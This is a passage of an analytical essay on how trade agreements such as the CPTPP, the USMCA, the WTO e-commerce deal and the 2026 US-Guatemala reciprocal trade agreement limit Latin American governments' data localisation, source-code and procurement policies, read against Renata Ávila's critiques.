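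Ávila adds that countries which adopt European standards have to pay for expert regulators without a market like Europe's to absorb the cost. This is a good argument that bargaining power is unequal, but "colonial" implies more than that. A country that fails the Commission's test still writes its own laws, and its companies can often receive European data under contracts that promise equivalent protection. Ackerman and Neubauer, who share many of Ávila's concerns about American platforms, recommend the GDPR's approach as a model for Mexico.

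### A health ministry's three demands

Suppose private hospitals in Mexico store patients' scans on a Canadian cloud company's servers in Toronto and use another Canadian company's AI to look for tumours. Mexico's health ministry wants to keep the scans in Mexico and see the AI's code, and would like a Mexican supplier. Both countries belong to the CPTPP and the USMCA, so if Canada objected to one of these measures, it could generally bring its complaint under whichever treaty suited it better.

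It is uncertain whether the CPTPP allows the storage rule, because the ministry would have to show that milder safeguards could not protect patients' privacy. The USMCA forbids the rule unless the ministry can prove under the general exceptions that it is necessary to protect health or enforce privacy law, so Canada would probably choose the USMCA. Ackerman and Neubauer note that only general exceptions apply, and read the article as forbidding Mexico to require local storage of health data. A cautious ministry might well conclude the same. The ministry may require local storage for scans from public hospitals, because they are government data, which neither digital chapter covers.

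Whether the ministry can demand the code depends on when and why it asks. A rule that every company must submit its code before selling diagnostic AI to hospitals would probably break the USMCA, unless a panel accepted the argument about a specific examination. The CPTPP may well permit the same rule, because specialised software that hospitals buy under negotiated contracts is probably not mass-market software. The USMCA would expressly allow the regulator to demand the code if it opened an investigation after the AI missed tumours. The ministry has the most freedom when it buys the AI for public hospitals and writes access to the code into the contract. Sanchez-Graells (2022), in *Protecting procurement's AI gatekeeping role in domestic law, and trade agreements?*, argues that governments need to preserve this option, because without the code a public buyer can barely understand how an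 algorithm works.

The ministry could not normally order private hospitals to use a Mexican supplier, because the treaties' services chapters forbid such discrimination unless a country has listed an exception. For public hospitals, the procurement chapters apply. The USMCA's procurement chapter covers only the United States and Mexico, so a Canadian bidder would rely on the CPTPP's. As with the city's cloud contract in Ávila's 2020 paper, the ministry must let the Canadian company compete on equal terms if the CPTPP chapter covers the contract. Otherwise, it may reserve the contract for a Mexican company.

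### Renegotiating as a region

Ávila names four obstacles to a different digital future: political will, weak regional institutions, money and the treaties. She considers the treaties the hardest to overcome because they shape domestic law and expose governments that prefer local suppliers to disputes worth millions. She wants to revise Latin America's trade agreements with the United States, its association agreements with the EU, every bilateral treaty, WTO law and the UN's intellectual property conventions. When she wrote, left-wing leaders governed most of the region's large economies or were about to, and she saw a rare chance for them to act together.

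In Ávila's utopia, a team of senior diplomats draws up a plan to renegotiate the clauses that hinder regional integration. The G20 countries suspend international trade disputes so Latin America can experiment with its own rules for data, patents and technology transfer. She also calls for alliances with Africa, the Middle East and Asia, and borrows the idea of a new non-aligned movement between the United States and China.

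A pause in disputes would be easier to agree on than new treaty texts. It has a precedent at the WTO, where members have repeatedly promised since 1995 not to bring one type of complaint about intellectual property. But the G20 could not commit New Zealand or Singapore, which are not G20 members. A pause would also protect a law only until the pause ended. If Chile required local storage during the pause and companies built data centres there, Canada could still challenge the law afterwards.

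Some Latin American governments have promoted these rules themselves, which complicates joint renegotiation. Chile spread CPTPP-style chapters through agreements with Uruguay, Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay, and in 2021 the South American trade bloc Mercosur adopted a similar e-commerce agreement. Morosini and colleagues cite a count in which Latin American countries had concluded 53 per cent of all trade agreements with provisions on e-commerce and data flows. About half of these were with other developing countries, mostly in the region.

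This makes a common front harder to build, but it also offers an easier start than Ávila's plan. Latin American governments could revise their agreements with each other without asking Washington or Brussels. Morosini and colleagues think that governments with commitments to outside powers may find it too difficult or costly to leave those agreements, and suggest adding binding commitments on development to new ones instead. Mexico would gain least from a regional revision, because it cannot change the USMCA without the consent of the United States and Canada.

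## Negotiations and evidence from 2023 to 2026

Ávila predicted that trade agreements would keep digital rules in place even after governments had changed their minds about them. The United States, which had done the most to promote the rules, was the first large government to change its mind. In October 2023 it withdrew its support for binding provisions on data flows, data localisation and source code in the Joint Statement Initiative at the WTO. According to Derechos Digitales' *The less visible side of the battle for digital rights and sovereignty* (2024), it said it was reviewing its position and wanted more "regulatory space". Congress was then debating how to regulate large technology companies, and a binding commitment to other WTO members could have ruled out some of the options.

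Kilic and Ávila had made much the same argument on behalf of poorer countries, and it is harder to dismiss now that the United States has used it for itself. The reversal is also limited evidence of lock-in, because the United States regained its freedom only in a negotiation that was still unfinished, while its USMCA commitments to Mexico and Canada stayed in force.

Rights groups disagreed about the reversal. More than 60 organisations welcomed it in a letter that Derechos Digitales quotes. But Jennifer Brody of Freedom House, an American democracy group, argued that it encourages localisation laws, which put personal data within easy reach of governments. She was speaking in a conference session transcribed in Digital Watch's *WS #180 Protecting Internet data flows in trade policy initiatives* (2024), and gave the example of Rwanda, where the government ordered companies to store data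 locally. Her argument is awkward for Ávila, a human rights lawyer who wants countries to keep more of their data at home. The power to require local servers is much safer in a country with independent courts, but a trade clause applies equally to countries with and without them.

The remaining negotiators settled on a text in 2024. In the same session, Mahrooz Khan of the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body with 16 member states, said that 82 countries supported the text and that it left out data flows, localisation and source code. Khan described the remaining provisions as helpful to electronic commerce but "not much legally binding". However, Jose (2026) explains in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* that one article permanently bans customs duties on electronic transmissions between the parties, covering both the content and the signal that carries it.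 The WTO text therefore omits the clauses that Ávila criticises most. Campaigners can claim some credit for this, but the American withdrawal probably mattered more.

Those clauses are still fairly uncommon elsewhere. Maciel's *Shaping the Global Data Economy* uses figures from TAPED, a University of Lucerne database of digital provisions in trade agreements. In September 2025, 74 of the 477 agreements in the database (about 16 per cent) had provisions on data flows, and 44 (about 9 per cent) had rules on localisation. The count gives a small bilateral deal the same weight as the CPTPP, so it is a poor measure of how much trade the clauses cover. But most agreements leave governments free on both points, so lock-in is so far a problem for particular countries, including Mexico, Chile and Peru.

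### Deadlock in Yaoundé

When WTO ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, they did not extend the moratorium on customs duties, which was up for renewal. They also did not add the new agreement to WTO law, although its supporters wanted them to.

The moratorium lapsed although nobody in the final dispute was asking to end it. Brazil and Turkey wanted another two years, in line with past practice. The United States first proposed a permanent ban, then one of nearly five years, arguing that businesses needed predictability. India and South Africa, which had threatened to block renewal in 2022, had stopped insisting on expiry, according to Jose. The American trade office, USTR, blamed Brazil and Turkey in its *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) for blocking an extension to the end of 2030 that the other 164 members accepted. *MC14 concludes with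 adopted decisions, progress on key outstanding issues*, a WTO news item reposted by the Shanghai university SUFE, lists a draft decision on e-commerce among the papers that members would take back to Geneva.

Members have not agreed on the moratorium since. Turkey said in May that it would no longer block a temporary extension, but the General Council, which runs the WTO between conferences, ended its October meeting without a decision. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* describes the moratorium as "currently lapsed". According to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026), the Director-General said on 30 November that no negotiating area had returned to substantive talks, and the next ministerial conference is not due until 2028. Members could still revive the moratorium sooner. It also lapsed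 after failed conferences in 1999 and 2003, and they restored it both times.

The campaign group GRAIN, which works with small farmers, treats the moratorium's lapse as a success for an effort led by Brazil. This overstates what Brazil asked for, but the episode supports the critics' preference for temporary commitments. The moratorium needed renewal every two years or so, which gave its opponents regular leverage that Chile does not have under a permanent clause in the CPTPP.

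The practical gain is small, though. No WTO member charged these duties while the moratorium lasted. Only Indonesia had created a tariff category for software and other digital goods, and it set the rate at zero. To collect a duty on a streamed film, a customs officer would have to establish where it came from, what it was worth and when it entered the country. Many governments have also promised elsewhere not to charge these duties. Jose reports that 23 WTO members agreed not to charge them to each other from 8 May 2026.

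Adding the agreement to WTO law requires consensus, so a single member can block it. India, Namibia and South Africa had long questioned whether a group of members could negotiate this way. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Digital divide splits another WTO ministerial* attributes the failure in Yaoundé to differences over the moratorium and to other internal divisions. On 28 March, 67 of the participants announced that they would put the agreement into effect among themselves through interim arrangements while continuing to try to bring it into the WTO.

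Other members then objected to their use of WTO staff and institutions. In July, Pakistan said it had no problem with the content of the agreement, but complained that members had not been consulted about making the Director-General the depositary, the official who receives ratifications. The United States, which had once wanted a much stronger text, said the agreement was not a WTO agreement, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). When the argument resumed in October, the United States denied that the Director-General had the authority to act as depositary, while the EU defended that authority, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026). The proposal to add the agreement to WTO law remained blocked.

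### Guatemala's agreement with the United States

After Yaoundé, the American trade office said that it would work outside the WTO with any interested partner, as it had already begun to do. CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026) compares ten Agreements on Reciprocal Trade that the second Trump administration concluded with individual governments, including Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador and Guatemala. All ten partners promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, not to make American companies hand over source code as a condition of doing business, and not to discriminate against those companies with digital services taxes, which are taxes on the revenue that large online companies earn in a country.

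Guatemala, Ávila's own country, signed the *Guatemala – United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026) on 30 January 2026. Every obligation in its digital section falls on Guatemala. The country must ensure the "free transfer of data across trusted borders" for business, but the agreement does not define a trusted border, and its main text has no public policy exception like the one in the CPTPP. If Guatemala's health ministry ordered private clinics to keep patient records in the country, Guatemala could not rely on such an exception or argue its case before a panel.

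The agreement leaves enforcement to the two governments. If one thinks the other has broken a promise, it should consult the other when practicable, and may then act under its own law. The United States can respond to a data law with tariffs on Guatemalan coffee or clothing, while a Guatemalan tariff would hardly affect the American economy. Guatemala isn't guaranteed its lower tariff even if it complies fully, because both governments keep the right to impose additional tariffs for reasons such as economic security.

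The source code clause has the same exception for specific investigations as the USMCA. The clauses for Argentina and Ecuador exclude government procurement, but those for Guatemala and El Salvador do not. A Mexican ministry that buys AI for public hospitals can require access to the code in the contract. If a Guatemalan ministry did the same, an American supplier could object that this was a forbidden condition for doing business. The ministry might answer that a buyer may choose its own terms, but Ávila's warnings about public contracts, which were weak when applied to the CPTPP's digital chapter, are stronger here.

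Malaysia got better terms. Its agreement allows the government to require access to software used in critical infrastructure, and requires data transfers only "with appropriate protections". Bilateral bargaining evidently produces uneven results, but the smallest countries do not always fare worse. Guatemala and El Salvador avoided the general promise on services that Argentina and Ecuador made, perhaps because their older free trade agreement with the United States already covers services.

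The United States may also end the deal and restore the higher tariff if Guatemala signs a new digital trade agreement with "certain countries", which the text does not name. For central government contracts covered by its trade agreements, Guatemala must exclude suppliers from many countries that have no procurement agreement with it. This would shut out Chinese cloud companies, for example. Both provisions would be hard to reconcile with Ávila's proposal for a non-aligned movement in technology.

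Indonesia's tariff deal with the United States gives Washington a kind of influence over data protection that Ávila called colonial when the EU exercised it. Under the deal, Indonesia must recognise the United States as a country that protects personal data adequately under Indonesian law. The European Commission at least judges other countries' laws by its own standard, whereas the United States secured a favourable judgement of its own law as part of a trade negotiation.

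Jose cites an analysis of nine American tariff deals by Digital Policy Alert, a group that tracks digital regulation. It found that the United States sought digital commitments by threatening higher tariffs on other goods, and did not offer to open its own market in return. This fits Ávila's account of pressure on weaker countries better than anything that happened at the WTO. Central America had promised little on data when she wrote her 2022 paper, but Guatemala has since promised much more.

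Either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, compared with six months for the CPTPP and the USMCA. The tariff would keep Guatemala in, and a president who wanted to withdraw would have to explain the cost to exporters. Any laws that Guatemala changed to comply would also stay in force after the agreement ended, until its Congress repealed them. Canal Antigua's *Guatemala por completar 101 compromisos en acuerdo arancelario con EE. UU* (2026) reported in September that the government had completed 44 of the 145 actions planned across 18 public institutions. In October, business representatives said that Guatemala needed to reform 20 laws, according to Prensa Libre's *Guatemala debe reformar 20 leyes para cumplir acuerdo comercial con EE. UU* (2026). Many of these changes may have little to do with data, because the agreement also covers medicines, car standards and cheese names.

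American pressure has moved from general rules to one-to-one bargaining, although other governments still work on shared texts such as the 67-member agreement. This shift exposes a weakness in the strategy Kilic and Ávila proposed in 2019, which aimed at a single negotiation in Geneva where poorer countries could combine their votes. Such a coalition could not protect Guatemala when it negotiated alone over its tariff rate.

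Mexico faces a similar imbalance in the USMCA, even though the treaty expires in 2036 unless all three governments agree to extend it. They can do so at a joint review scheduled for July 2026, and if any of them declines, they must meet again every year. Critics of lock-in should welcome this process, since in principle it gives Mexico a chance to reopen the digital chapter. But Mexico sends most of its exports to the United States and has much more to lose from uncertainty about the treaty than the United States does, so Washington can use the same review to ask for more concessions.

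### Do free data flows hold back local industry?

All this concerns what governments are allowed to do. There is little evidence on the economic question of whether the clauses make poorer countries' technology industries smaller. In 2024 Khan, who supports open data flows, was still calling for more evidence on the economic effects of localisation, especially in developing countries.

Economists have studied customs duties more closely. GRAIN cites an estimate by Rashmi Banga, published by the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, that the moratorium cost the global South 56 billion dollars in revenue between 2017 and 2020. Economists using other models, including some at the OECD, find that the revenue would be limited, that higher prices for consumers and businesses would probably outweigh it, and that a general consumption tax would be more efficient. They disagree partly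 about what counts as a loss. Jose explains that duties once collected on goods such as printed books are a small part of the loss, and that the larger part is revenue some governments would like to collect from digital services. The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on how many of those services a country could tax at the border.

None of these figures measures the effect of a data flow clause. One argument for both tariffs and local storage rules is that they can protect young companies where a government cannot afford subsidies. The usual reply is that such protection works only in a market large enough to sustain those companies. Maciel similarly argues that a foreign company required to store data locally may prefer to leave a small market. Brazil could probably persuade a cloud provider to build a data centre, while Guatemala might lose the service.

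Chile accepted the clauses, and its exports of web and email hosting rose from 43.1 million dollars in 2015 to 392.1 million in 2024, according to *Experiencia de Chile con su política comercial digital*, a presentation of customs data by the Servicio Nacional de Aduanas. The rise is weak evidence that free data flows helped a local industry, because exports had already reached 228.6 million in 2022, before the CPTPP took effect in Chile, and 99.9 per cent of the 2024 total went to the United States, which is not a member.

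That concentration also raises doubts about how local the industry is. A Chilean hosting company would normally have customers in Peru or Argentina as well. If subsidiaries of American companies ran servers in Chile and billed their parents for the service, almost all sales would go to one country. Google, for instance, has operated a data centre outside Santiago since 2015. The customs figures do not identify the exporters' owners, so this is a guess. If it is right, Chile gets construction work, some jobs and tax revenue, while the profits and control of the data go abroad.

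Software exports are slightly better evidence about Chilean companies. Exports of original software design were only 71.5 million dollars in 2024, but 43 per cent went to the United States and 35 per cent to Latin America, which looks more like ordinary companies selling to customers. The number of companies that export information technology services rose from 178 in 2022 to 254 in 2024, the first two years under the CPTPP. This increase is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Ávila's claim, that free data flows crush local firms. It does not refute the weaker claim that more firms might have grown, or grown larger, if Chile had been able to favour them.

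India stayed out of both the CPTPP and the Joint Statement Initiative, but its government still developed Agri Stack, a national database of farmers, with Microsoft. GRAIN says this gave the company detailed information on 80 million people, from land records to health histories. No data flow clause forced India to do this. A government that lacks cloud capacity, or prefers to buy it, can become dependent on a foreign company without signing a trade agreement.

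The same applies to AI. Even if Guatemala could keep every hospital scan in the country and make hospitals share them, a local start-up would still need processors to train a model, engineers who had not left for better-paid jobs abroad, and several years of funding before it sold anything. Data rules affect only the supply of data. This limit fits Ávila's 2018 account of three constraints better than it fits the central role she gave trade agreements in 2020.

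Maciel takes a position between Ávila's and her opponents'. She thinks free data flows can make technological dependence more permanent, because companies invest in the valuable work elsewhere, and that freeing data is not enough for development without industrial and competition policy. She suggests exceptions specifically for development, and treaty commitments that take effect alongside real technical help. A development exception would give an economics ministry a lawful reason to favour local firms for a time, which the CPTPP's public policy exception probably does not. Poorer countries would still have to persuade richer ones to accept it.

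### Ávila's work since 2023

Ávila still opposes these agreements. Her biography in OFA Symposium's *Renata Avila* (2025), a conference programme, describes her as a vocal critic of restrictive digital trade agreements and says she wants data sovereignty and new technologies to serve economic justice. Tech Policy Press' *Renata Ávila* lists her as a board member of the Just Net Coalition, which GRAIN includes among the groups challenging big technology companies. She has also held a seat on the UN working group on data governance, where governments discuss data without negotiating tariffs. The group can recommend principles but cannot release Guatemala or Mexico from a treaty.

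At the Open Knowledge Foundation, she has been working on what "open" should mean in the age of AI. At the conference in November 2025, she was to present the foundation's plan to rewrite its Open Definition, its 2005 standard for when data or content counts as open. The foundation cites the rise of AI and the concentration of cloud power as reasons, and wants to prevent "openwashing", in which companies call a product open when it is not.

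This work is in tension with her argument about trade. Under the existing definition, anyone may reuse open data for any purpose. If Lima published its traffic data on those terms, a Peruvian start-up could use it for free, but so could Google, which has far more computing power to analyze it. In her 2022 paper, Ávila argued that small countries should be able to keep some data for themselves, and a city cannot do that with data it has already opened to everyone.
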